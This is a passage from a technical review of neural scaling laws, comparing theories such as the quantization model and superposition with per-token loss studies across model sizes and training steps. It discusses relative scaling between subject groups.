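| Kaplan and colleagues, joint law | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The theory predicts that the data exponent is always the smaller of the two, but in three of the four fits it is the larger. Michaud and colleagues discuss such mismatches in another appendix, using a collection of published exponents. Most of the points from one early study lay on the side their theory predicts, and Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their formula than to the rival prediction that the two exponents are equal. They concluded that the results were too messy to settle the question. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit,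 published the following year, removes the support that the Chinchilla exponents gave the theory.

Kaplan and colleagues' exponents are a poor test of a theory about reducible loss, because their fits had no term for irreducible loss. Michaud and colleagues also omitted this term from their own fit to six Pythia models, which gave a parameter exponent of 0.083. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov added an irreducible loss to the same fit, which nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error almost tenfold. The Chinchilla fits do include an irreducible loss, so the last row of the table is the more serious problem for the theory.

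One likely problem is the assumption that parameters and data limit the number of quanta separately. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, and that a developer can make up for too few parameters with more data, or for too little data with more parameters. They also treat the quanta as independent, although a network may need some skills before it can learn others.

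Michaud and colleagues also looked more directly for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, that is, by how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on each token. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of cases of continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank with a slope of about −1.24, while a scaling exponent of 0.083 implies −1.08. They put the uncertainty in the measured slope at 0.2 or more. On artificial data with a known slope of −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. With errors that large, the agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

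### Five hundred parity problems

The artificial data came from an experiment that tested whether the mechanism can work at all. Each input was a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits was a 1, and its position indicated which of 500 subtasks the network had to do. Each subtask had its own fixed set of three positions among the last 100 bits. The right answer was 0 if the bits in those positions added up to an even number, and 1 otherwise. For example, if a subtask used positions 4, 19 and 77 of those 100, and the bits there were 1, 0 and 1, the answer was 0 because they add up to 2.

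Michaud and colleagues set the frequencies of the subtasks to follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about 35 per cent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units for 200,000 steps, using 20,000 examples per step. In other runs, they trained networks with repeated passes over a fixed dataset of between 10,000 and 5 million examples.

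On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, so the drops came at different times, and the mean loss fell along an approximate power law. The mean loss also fell along an approximate power law as network size or the dataset grew, and each subtask had a rough threshold of network size or data below which the networks did not learn it.

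The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory gives 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. This is partly because learning time was proportional to frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so the networks learned the rare subtasks sooner than expected. Putting −0.81 into the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The list of subtasks also stopped at 500, while the theory assumes an infinite list, and the shorter tail steepens the curve. For data, the exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this happened because they stopped each run when its mean test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the subtasks. When they also counted the subtasks learned after that point, the total grew with the amount of data about as predicted.

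Abrupt parts can therefore add up to a power law, but the parts in this experiment were abrupt because of the task chosen. Knowing two of the three bits gives no information about whether the sum is even, so a network that has learned only part of the rule does no better than guessing. With text, partial knowledge can help. A network that has learned only that the next word is a verb can already make a better prediction. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and on most tokens of real text they found improvement at several model sizes instead of a single drop.

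### The effect of one rare behaviour on the mean

Suppose that a behaviour decides one token in a million. Before learning it, a model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 per cent, and afterwards 90 per cent, which saves 5 nats. The mean loss falls by

5 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats.

Learning the behaviour lowers the model's average loss by 0.000005 nats. The random variation between training runs, about 0.02 nats, is 4,000 times as large. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for parameter count, doubling the parameters of a model with a loss of 2.5 nats lowers its loss by about 0.13 nats, roughly 26,000 times as much as the behaviour does. A model with 500 million parameters would need only 13,000 more to lower its loss by as much as the behaviour does.

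In the quantization model with α = 0.076, a behaviour this rare would be roughly the 33,000th quantum in order of frequency. If a network had just learned it, doubling the network's size would add the next 33,000 quanta, all rarer. If each saved 5 nats on the tokens where it applies, together they would lower the mean loss by about 0.11 nats, and a plot of the mean would show an unremarkable downward slope.

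Even a loss curve accurate to seven decimal places would show only that something had improved, but not what it was. The mean also weights a behaviour by how often it matters in the sampled text, which may have little to do with how much it matters to users. For example, a developer could care most about whether a model can give instructions for making a particular poison, even if such instructions make up only a millionth of the text.

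Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers might forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. For instance, a network that needed 1,000 examples to learn the behaviour above would need about a billion tokens of training text. Such a forecast depends on the behaviour's frequency and the number of examples required, neither of which appears in the loss curve.

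### Power laws in the data without discrete skills

A sum over an unlearned tail can also produce a power law in a model without skills. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, describe an earlier model by Maloney and colleagues in which each input is a long list of continuous numbers. The variance of the jth number across inputs is proportional to j^−(α+1), and the learner is a form of linear regression, so it only estimates coefficients. With N parameters and D examples, it can estimate the effects of at most about min(N, D) of these numbers. The error comes from the variance it has not accounted for, which is the same tail sum as in Michaud and colleagues' derivation, so the error falls as a power law with exponent α.

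Linear regression can even reproduce the quantization model's prediction that the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent. In Sous and Winer's own version, most input features are zero in most examples, and the jth is non-zero with a probability that falls as a power of j. If that probability is proportional to j^−(α+1), only about the first D^(1/(α+1)) features will be non-zero anywhere in D examples. The number of quanta that a network can learn from D examples grows in the same way. Much of the test error then comes from features that never occurred in training, which makes the data exponent smaller. So even if measurements had agreed with the quantization model about the exponents, they would not have shown that networks learn discrete skills.

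*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* bases a third theory on two measured properties of real text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, approximately as n^−b. Uncertainty about the next token also falls toward a floor as more of the preceding text is known, and the gap to that floor shrinks as n^−g, where n is now the number of preceding tokens known.

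A correlation estimated from D tokens has a random error of about 1/√D, so weaker correlations can't be distinguished from noise. A model can therefore learn to use tokens only up to the distance n at which the correlation strength, n^−b, equals 1/√D. This distance is proportional to D^(1/(2b)). With more data, the model can use more distant tokens, and its reducible loss falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

| Text | g | b | Predicted data exponent, g/(2b) |
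|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

Small models trained on the two collections had loss curves consistent with both predictions. This is a stronger test than the quantization model has passed, since the exponents differ between the texts and the theory has no adjustable constant for fitting the curves. The predictions still depend partly on trained models, because g comes from their losses at different context lengths. The theory has been checked only where the usable context is a few tens of tokens, while current models can process more than 100,000.

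This theory also has thresholds, because a model can't use tokens at a given distance until it has enough data. Doubling the distance on TinyStories takes about 3.4 times as much data. But these thresholds apply to distance, and they don't require a model to acquire any particular skill all at once.

### Loss curves without a power law in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues went further and removed the power law from the data. They made a random network of about 8,000 points, each linked to 13 others on average, and generated sequences by walking from point to point along randomly chosen links. All the points came up about equally often, and so did the links from each point. They then trained small two-layer Transformers to predict the next point.

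The loss still followed a power law above its floor. The exponent averaged 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. As a check, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted exponential curves, which had a mean squared error about 7 times as large as the power-law fits for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

A power law in data is unsurprising here, because the task amounts to learning a table of probabilities, and counting how often each link occurs would give an excess loss proportional to 1/D. The power law in parameters is harder to explain. If each point's row of the table were a quantum, the quanta would all be about equally common. Under the quantization model, the loss would then fall linearly with network size until the network had room for every row.

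Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data progressively more like language. The parameter exponent averaged 0.98 for text generated from the frequencies of pairs of adjacent tokens. It was 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer Transformer and about 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer one. For real web text it was also about 0.50, or 0.35 with different training settings. The structure of the data evidently affects the exponent, even if it is not needed for a power law to appear.

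Applying the random-walk result to language models calls for caution, because the exponents depended on a careful search for training settings and their fitted values changed with the range of sizes included in the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues also raised, but did not test, the possibility that power laws develop inside the network during training even when the data has none.

### Sharing space inside the network

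*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation for how networks might improve gradually at everything at once. A network represents each feature of its input, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in a space. The number of dimensions is the network's width. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. When a network uses these to represent more features than it has dimensions, the features are said to be in superposition. They then interfere with one another, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates the others.

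Liu and colleagues trained a small model to compress lists of features into a narrow space and then recover them. They controlled how much superposition the model used by changing weight decay, a training setting. With little superposition, the model represented the most common features and ignored the rest. The loss was then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the quantization model, and it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

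With strong superposition, the model represented every feature, and its errors came from interference between them. The squared overlap between two typical feature directions is about one divided by the width, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. This held whether the feature frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law, unless they were very uneven. A network with little superposition should start to represent a rare feature once it is wide enough, whereas a network with strong superposition already represents the feature, and widening it reduces the interference.

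To test which regime describes real language models, Liu and colleagues examined four model families with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The directions representing tokens overlapped about as much as the theory predicts for strong superposition. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to but not equal to the predicted −1. However, their small model has no Transformer layers, and they treat tokens as the features. In real models, width and depth also tend to increase together, so an exponent fitted to width may partly reflect depth.

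Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine this result with two others in what they call a universality hypothesis: the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and network designs, and only the coefficients differ. Their formula is

L = c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/d + L∞

where m is the network's width, d is its number of layers, and t is training time, adjusted for the learning rate. The exponent for training time comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the network's predictions become more confident, the adjustments it makes in training shrink, which slows learning in a way that depends little on the data. The term for depth assumes that the layers do similar work and average out one another's errors.

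If width and depth grow in proportion, each is proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters, so the parameter exponent is one-third. The data exponent is also about one-third when training uses each token once. Both are close to the exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla law, which are hard to explain with the quantization model.

Liu and Gore say that their hypothesis still needs verification, and the evidence is uneven. When they left the exponent for training time free, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models, all near one-third. But they had only six Pythia models to fit three constants for width and depth. Barkeshli and colleagues found parameter exponents from 0.35 to 1.03, depending on the data and training settings. That range fits poorly with a fixed exponent, although their models were very small. Data exponents predicted from text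 statistics are lower, at 0.14 to 0.19. To explain this, Liu and Gore suggest that the data determines the exponent early in training, while predictions are still uncertain, and that the fixed exponent applies later.

### Steps and slopes with the same mean

Two hypothetical families of models can have the same loss curve even if one learns each token abruptly and the other improves gradually on all tokens. In the first family, the reducible loss on any token is either 5 nats or zero, and each tenfold increase in scale reduces the loss to zero on a fifth of the tokens still at 5 nats. In the second, every token has the same reducible loss, and each tenfold increase in scale lowers it by a fifth.

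| Scale | First family: tokens still at 5 nats | Second family: loss on every token | Mean reducible loss of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 16.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 12.8% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 8.2% | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The families have the same mean at every scale, so measuring the mean cannot distinguish them. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with abrupt changes in the parts being averaged, but it is not evidence for them. It also does not show that a model's abilities will develop gradually.

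Losses on individual tokens would immediately distinguish these two families. This is harder with real models, because the quantization model also allows gradual improvement on a token. Michaud and colleagues suggest that some predictions depend on many quanta, which a network learns at different scales, so even the loss on one token averages over several steps. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

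A sudden drop in the loss on a token is also open to doubt when there is only one training run at each model size, because it could be an accident of that run. Michaud and colleagues propose training several models of each size from different random starting points. If the drop disappears when the runs are averaged, it was probably noise. However, the average will also slope gently if every run drops sharply but at a slightly different size, so the individual curves are still needed to tell the two cases apart.

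## Loss measured token by token

Researchers record the loss on individual tokens at many points in training, or in many models of different sizes, to see whether it falls suddenly or gradually. They have done this for models with 14 million to 175 billion parameters. The loss drops suddenly on some tokens, falls gradually on others, and rises on others while the average is falling. Studies differ on how common each pattern is.

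### Tokens that improve, stall or get worse

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied six models from Meta's OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They had 18 to 36 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each model, and measured every checkpoint's perplexity on 102,350 tokens from 50 Project Gutenberg texts.

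A straight line was fitted to each token's perplexity from a chosen point in training to the end. A token counted as improving if the line sloped down and the slope was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and as getting worse if it sloped significantly up. A token was stagnant if it had no significant slope and its perplexity at both the start and the end was within 5 per cent of its average. About 40 per cent of tokens met none of these criteria, mostly because their perplexity swung too widely.

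The stagnant tokens were mainly prepositions, articles, punctuation marks and the later parts of words. Tokens that had stopped improving in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training had also stopped in the larger models. But many tokens that had stopped improving in the 175-billion-parameter model by that stage were still improving in the smaller ones.

Every model also had tokens whose perplexity fell early in training and then rose, even though perplexity on the whole validation set was falling. Xia and colleagues tracked the tokens that got worse in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that, in larger models, their perplexity rose for a while and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. They could not work out what these tokens had in common. Neither part of speech nor position in the text set them apart.

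Some of these rises must be due to chance. Even if no token had a real trend, a test at the 5 per cent level would find a rise in about 2.5 per cent of them, and probably in more, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. But chance would not make the loss rise on the same tokens in models that Meta trained separately, so this agreement is better evidence of a real effect than the individual slopes. All six models learned from the same data, though, and Xia and colleagues do not know whether the data, the training objective or the optimizer causes the rises.

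### Similar predictions at equal perplexity

Xia and colleagues then plotted the perplexity of each group of tokens against the model's perplexity on the whole validation set. The curves for different model sizes largely overlapped, so a large model early in training and a small model late in training predicted each group about equally well if they had the same overall perplexity. The average score on 74 multiple-choice tasks also depended much more on overall perplexity than on model size.

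This is good evidence that aggregate loss is informative about its parts, at least within one family of models. It extends Kaplan and colleagues' result for books and Wikipedia to groups of tokens chosen by how they behave in training. But each curve is an average over many tokens, so two models could still differ on individual tokens.

The exception was the group of tokens chosen because they got worse in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On these tokens, that model's perplexity kept rising, while the perplexity of larger models with the same overall perplexity rose and then fell. Part of this difference may come from how the tokens were selected, since a token that got worse by chance in one model would not be expected to get worse in another.

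Xia and colleagues found a clearer exception by looking for text that small models predict better than large ones. Such text was surprisingly hard to find. When they replaced between 20 and 100 per cent of the tokens in film and television subtitles with random ones, larger models still had lower perplexity. Larger models also had lower perplexity on the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

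They succeeded by generating text with two models at once. At each position, they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probability for each token from the 125-million-parameter model's, discarded the negative results and chose the next token from the rest. For example, a token with probability 0.30 in the small model and 0.10 in the large one would score 0.20. Perplexity on the resulting text rose with model size in both OPT and GPT-Neo, a separate family trained on different data. The text was mostly grammatical but odd, as in "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great."

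Checkpoints of the larger models showed that they improved on this text too at first, then got worse. Although the text is artificial and little human writing resembles it, the result shows that one model can have a lower loss than another on nearly all human writing and a higher loss elsewhere. Models with the same overall perplexity also had different losses on this text.

### Losses on ten million tokens of the Pile

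Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set, using seven Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models predicted a greater share of the tokens almost perfectly. These tokens contributed very little to the mean loss. Most of it came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), where the model had given the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. The aggregate loss therefore mostly measures how badly a model predicts difficult tokens, and changes among the many tokens that are already easy would barely affect it.

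The distribution of Pythia's per-token losses did not have two peaks. Under the simplest version of the quantization model, it would have one peak for tokens the network has learned to predict and another for the rest.

On some individual tokens, the loss dropped at one model size and hardly changed at the others, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first pattern monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many. They looked through many curves but give no percentages, so "most" is an informal estimate.

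### A learning time for each token

Wang and colleagues had much more data, from over 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese, English, mathematics and code. They followed token losses along three measures of scale:

| Quantity varied | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 300 billion tokens |
| Training data | 50 runs of a model with 290 million parameters | 1 billion to 35 billion tokens |
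| Model size | 60 models trained on 10 billion tokens each | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

The largest model and the longest training run were in separate experiments. The 6-billion-parameter models were trained on a thirtieth as much text as the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

For each token, Wang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here runs from a high plateau down to a low one:

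ℓ(x) = ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(x − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the measure of scale and ℓ_after is the loss on the low plateau. Δ is the total fall in loss, λ is how abrupt the fall is, and τ is the learning time, the point where the loss falls most steeply. If the loss on a token falls from 6 nats to 1, with τ at 40 billion training tokens and λ at 0.5 per billion, the loss is 5.5 nats at 35.6 billion tokens, 3.5 at 40 billion and 1.5 at 44.4 billion. Doubling λ would halve the number of training tokens needed for the loss to fall from 5.5 nats to 1.5. Wang and colleagues also allowed Δ to be negative, so that the curve could describe a token whose loss rose.

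They repeated the longest run with different random seeds and compared the same tokens across three runs. In the examples they show, the loss on a token fell at about the same point in each run. Michaud and colleagues had proposed repeating runs to distinguish real drops from noise, and these examples suggest that at least some drops during training are real.

The learning times spread over the whole of training. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later on, roughly following a power law. The order also made sense:

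- It learned common tokens earlier than rare ones.
- Tokens that it could predict from a few preceding words came before those that needed hundreds of tokens of context.
- Books, papers and general web pages came first on average, then mathematics, and then worked reasoning and code.

If the fitted times were only noise, they would not line up with frequency and context length in this way.

Most of the falls were small, however, with a median Δ of 0.815. If that figure is in nats, the model's probability for the right token typically rose by a factor of about 2.3, which is far less than a change from ignorance to near-certainty.

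### Rebuilding the aggregate curve

The slope of a sigmoid is close to zero on both plateaus and has a single hump between them. Wang and colleagues call this hump the token's learning pulse. Since the aggregate loss is the mean of the token losses, it falls at a rate equal to the mean of all the pulses.

To find out what gives the aggregate curve its shape, they replaced each token's pulse with the average pulse, centred on that token's own learning time. This removes every difference between tokens except when the model learns them. The sum of these identical pulses closely matched the speed at which the real aggregate loss fell, for training steps, data and model size. They also tested the method on a much smaller model, with 19 million parameters, using four combinations of training text and tokenizer. The reconstruction explained 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variation in the speed.

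The match explains how learning times could produce a scaling law. If the reducible loss falls as x^(−α), its rate of decrease is proportional to x^(−α−1), so the number of tokens learned per unit of x must fall in the same way. With α = 0.1, a model at ten times the scale learns about one-thirteenth as many tokens per unit of x. But the next tenfold increase in scale spans ten times as many units of x, so the model learns about 79 per cent as many tokens during it as during the previous tenfold increase.

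Wang and colleagues tested this link by training a small Transformer on artificial arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The calculations had ten levels of length, and only the final answer counted towards the loss. When all ten levels were equally common in the training data, the aggregate loss fell in a nearly straight line over most of training instead of following a power law. The losses on individual answers still fell in steps, with short calculations first. In this task, the shape of the aggregate curve depended on the mix of difficulties in the data.

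As with the parity problems, though, the choice of task makes steps likely.

### Whether the sigmoid creates the steps

A sigmoid has only one steepest point, so fitting one to each token's loss curve gives every token a single learning time. Suppose the loss on a token falls from 6 nats to 4 after 20 billion training tokens and from 4 to 2 after 80 billion. The fitted curve must either follow one drop and miss the other or slope gently across both. Either way, the analysis counts one learning event instead of two. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to pick out the dominant event, and do not claim that it describes the loss exactly.

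However, the sigmoid can fit a gradual fall, because a token that improved slowly throughout training would get a small λ. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the abruptness of the curves but assumed the number of falls per token.

The close match with the aggregate curve can't justify that assumption, because errors in the fits to individual tokens can cancel out when averaged, just as real changes in token losses can. The similarity of the pulses is also weaker evidence than it looks. In each of seven categories of text, the average pulse had almost the same shape as the overall average, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 (1 means the same shape). But each category's pulse was an average over many tokens, and lining up noisy curves at their steepest fitted point tends to produce a similar hump whatever the individual curves look like.

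A better test would be to hide some checkpoints, fit one sigmoid, two sigmoids and a gradual curve to each token's remaining losses, and see which predicts the hidden losses best. Wang and colleagues have published the losses of a million tokens across training, so other researchers could run this test.

Wang and colleagues' results may conflict less than they seem to with Michaud and colleagues' finding of tokens whose loss falls in many steps. The largest Pythia model that Michaud and colleagues compared had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, while Wang and colleagues' largest model used only about 12 times as much computation per token as their smallest. A token whose loss fell at 30 million, 300 million and 3 billion parameters would show three falls in the wider range but only one in the narrower range, which starts at about 400 million. The narrower range of model sizes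 would not explain the single falls that Wang and colleagues fitted over the course of training, where the range was much wider.

Both studies support the claim that models learn different tokens at different scales. Neither shows that models learn a typical token in a single step, and the Pythia results are evidence against this.

### Choosing text the model is about to learn

Wang and colleagues also used learning times to speed up training. They first trained a model with 290 million parameters and estimated the learning times of a billion candidate tokens. Next, they ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking passages and fewer of the low-ranking. Validation loss fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture.

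A second method updated the mixture throughout a run of 5 billion tokens to favour the passages with the largest predicted fall in loss. It reached the same validation loss about 1.12 times as fast. Both methods need loss measurements from an earlier run, but a developer could reuse those measurements for several later runs on the same text.

The gains were larger on the arithmetic task. Wang and colleagues resumed training a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and each time moved 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples the model had already learned to examples it was about to learn. The model reached a target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast. The fitted pulses came earlier but were no taller, so the model learned more answers sooner but did not learn each one more abruptly.

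These experiments show that learning times contain useful information that the aggregate loss does not. They are weaker evidence that tokens are learned in sudden steps, because favouring text whose loss is about to fall should also help if each token improves gradually, provided that different tokens improve at different stages. The method that updated the mixture throughout training predicted each passage's loss with a smooth power law.

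### Gains and losses that cancel

Sigmoids leave out much of what happens to token losses from one checkpoint to the next. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied this movement in models with between 14 million and 472 million parameters. They started from a feature of the aggregate curve. On log-log axes, the loss falls along a fairly straight line for the first few thousand training steps, then bends and follows a much flatter line. After the bend, the loss at step T is approximately

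L(T) = L_d × (t_d/T)^r

where t_d is the step at which the curve bends, L_d is the loss at that point, and r is the exponent for the rest of training. The table includes OLMo-7B, an existing open model, for comparison:

| Parameters | Loss at the bend, L_d | Exponent afterwards, r | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 78 million | 3.38 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
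| 7 billion (OLMo) | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

After the bend, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by 0.9 per cent in the smallest model and by 2.4 per cent in the one with 472 million parameters.

Mircea and colleagues attribute the bend to what they call zero-sum learning, in which an improvement on some tokens comes with a nearly equal deterioration on others. They measured it by comparing the loss on each validation token at step t with its loss at step 2t, and calculating

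D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / (sum of the sizes of the changes).

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the increases and decreases in loss cancel completely. Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −0.5, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.2 nats. The changes add up to −0.2 and their sizes add up to 1.4, so D is 1 − 0.2/1.4, or about 0.86.

Around the bend, D rose from about 0.5 to about 0.95, which means that the deterioration elsewhere for each nat of improvement rose from a third of a nat to 0.90 nats. Over the same period, the average size of a change, whether up or down, fell only from about 0.75 to 0.5 nats. The change in the aggregate loss is this average size multiplied by 1 − D, so it shrank from 0.375 to 0.025 nats. Cancellation accounts for a factor of 10 in that reduction, and smaller changes for a factor of 1.5.

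After the bend, the loss on a typical token changed by 0.5, about twenty times the 0.025 change in the average. Most of the movement in individual tokens did not show in the average.

To find out why the changes cancel, Mircea and colleagues applied the same formula to the tokens' gradients, parameter by parameter, which measured how far the gradients of different tokens pushed a parameter in opposite directions. Calculating every token's gradient separately would have taken too much computation, so they used an approximation and checked it against the exact calculation in models with up to 144 million parameters. The approximation gave lower values but showed the same pattern. Opposition was already high at the start of training and peaked at about the time of the bend.

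They also found that, after the bend, the change in each token's loss from a single training step was almost perfectly correlated with the change its gradient predicted. This counts against the idea that the steps were too large and overshot the best values for some tokens. The loss also became less sharply curved around the time of the bend, which would make overshooting less likely.

Larger models have a lower loss at the bend and improve faster after it. Most of the difference in loss was there by step 32, long before the bend, so it probably has little to do with cancellation. After the bend, rises and falls in the loss on individual tokens cancelled less in larger models, which fits their faster improvement. Yet the average opposition per parameter was greater in larger models. Mircea and colleagues suggest that the improvement depends on the number of parameters with low opposition,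 since these can still move in directions that help many tokens at once, and larger models had more of them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the opposition directly.

D can be high even if lowering the loss on some tokens does not require raising it on others. If training only changed the parameters at random, about half of the token losses would rise and half would fall, and D would be close to 1. D was lower when Mircea and colleagues compared checkpoints further apart, so some of the changes were probably temporary.

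Some opposition is also unavoidable. Some texts continue "Her name was" with "Anna" and others with "Mary". Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, raising one name's probability lowers the total left for the others. Even when a model gives each name the right probability, individual sentences still produce strong gradients, which cancel out on average. A larger model can't remove this conflict because it comes from the irreducible part of the loss. The measurements do not separate it from conflicts that a better model could resolve.

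### Rare words and human reading times

A model can have a lower loss on every token and still be worse for some purposes. Psycholinguists use language models to study reading, because people tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict. They call the loss on a word its surprisal, and test how well it predicts the time people spend reading the word.

Larger language models predict text better, but several studies cited by Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* found that their surprisal fits reading times worse. Earlier work by Oh and Schuler found that the fit also starts to deteriorate after a model has seen about two billion tokens of training data, a tiny fraction of what developers now use.

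To explain this, Oh, Yue and Schuler compared the errors of four families of models on four collections of reading times. Model size had the strongest effect on the rarest words, which larger models predicted too accurately to match human readers. For example, a small model might give a rare technical term a probability of one in 3,000, a surprisal of 8 nats, while a large model gives it one in 20, a surprisal of 3 nats. If people slow down as they would for an 8-nat word, the reading time predicted from the large model's surprisal will be too short, even though the large model predicted the word better.

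Word frequency also explains the effect of training data. Models of every size learned to predict rare words late in training, and larger models learned to predict them more accurately. Wang and colleagues also found that models learn rare tokens later than common ones. Longer training and larger size therefore both improve predictions most on rare words, which models already predict better than human readers do.

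The larger model is better by both aggregate loss and a full record of token losses, so researchers could detect this decline only by comparing the token losses with data from human readers.

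## Loss compared between groups of text

Exam questions on one subject, or prose from one country, have an average loss of their own, which can fall faster or slower than the average for all text. Held and colleagues, in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured such differences with 255 models trained for the purpose. They trained 85 models on each of three corpora, or bodies of text:

- CommonPile, which contains only openly licensed and public-domain text, including many academic papers and legal documents
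- DCLM Baseline, a filtered crawl of the web
- Nemotron-CC, which combines web pages with synthetic rephrasings

Held and colleagues used one architecture for all the models and chose the training settings with a fixed rule based on a model's width and compute budget. At each of seven budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, they trained models of many sizes and used the best size, so the 85 models trained on a corpus give only seven points for each scaling curve. Chinchilla's training took about 6,000 times as much computation as their largest budget.

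### The ratio of two power laws

Suppose that the loss on each group of text follows a power law in compute, F. A baseline group has a loss of a₁F^(−β₁) and a comparison group has a loss of a₂F^(−β₂). Dividing the comparison group's loss by the baseline's gives

G(F) = (a₂/a₁) × F^(β₁ − β₂) = gF^d

Held and colleagues call this a relative scaling law. The constant g sets the initial ratio, and d is the difference between the two exponents. If the comparison group starts with the higher loss, a negative d means it is catching up and a positive d means it is falling further behind. If d is zero, the ratio is the same at every scale.

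Here are their losses on science and humanities questions for models trained on Nemotron-CC:

| Compute | Science and mathematics (STEM) | Humanities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.45 | 3.16 | 1.29 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.03 |

The exponents are 0.098 for STEM and 0.146 for humanities, so d is about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by 0.89.

The average of the two losses would not reveal this. On a test made up equally of both groups, the mean loss falls from 2.81 to 1.59. At 10¹⁹ operations, a single power law through those two values gives a loss of 2.109, while the mean of the two separate power laws is 2.105, a difference too small for any experiment of this kind to detect.

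The relative law has two weaknesses as a forecast. It doesn't stop the ratio at 1, so after another tenfold increase in compute the humanities loss would be 8 per cent below the STEM loss. It also leaves out irreducible loss. If two groups have irreducible losses of 1.0 and 1.5 nats, and each has 1.0 nat of reducible loss, a larger model that halves the reducible loss on both raises the ratio from 1.25 (2.5/2.0) to 1.33 (2.0/1.5). The fitted d would be positive even though the model had improved by the same amount on each group.

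### Academic subjects

The subject losses come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and are calculated on the correct answer, given the question. In the usual format, the model sees the options and only the letter of the answer is scored. With this scoring, compute explained 28 per cent of the variation in loss. It explained 61 per cent when Held and colleagues scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. The smoothness of these curves therefore depends partly on how the answer is scored.

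They report how far each group of subjects was behind STEM at the smallest and largest budgets:

| Training corpus | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous, including health and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → under 5% | 16% → under 5% | 19% → under 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → level |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → level | 8% → level |

(The Nemotron-CC losses quoted earlier put humanities 29 per cent above STEM at the smallest budget. Dividing the gap by the humanities loss instead gives 22 per cent, which is closer to the 21 per cent reported.)

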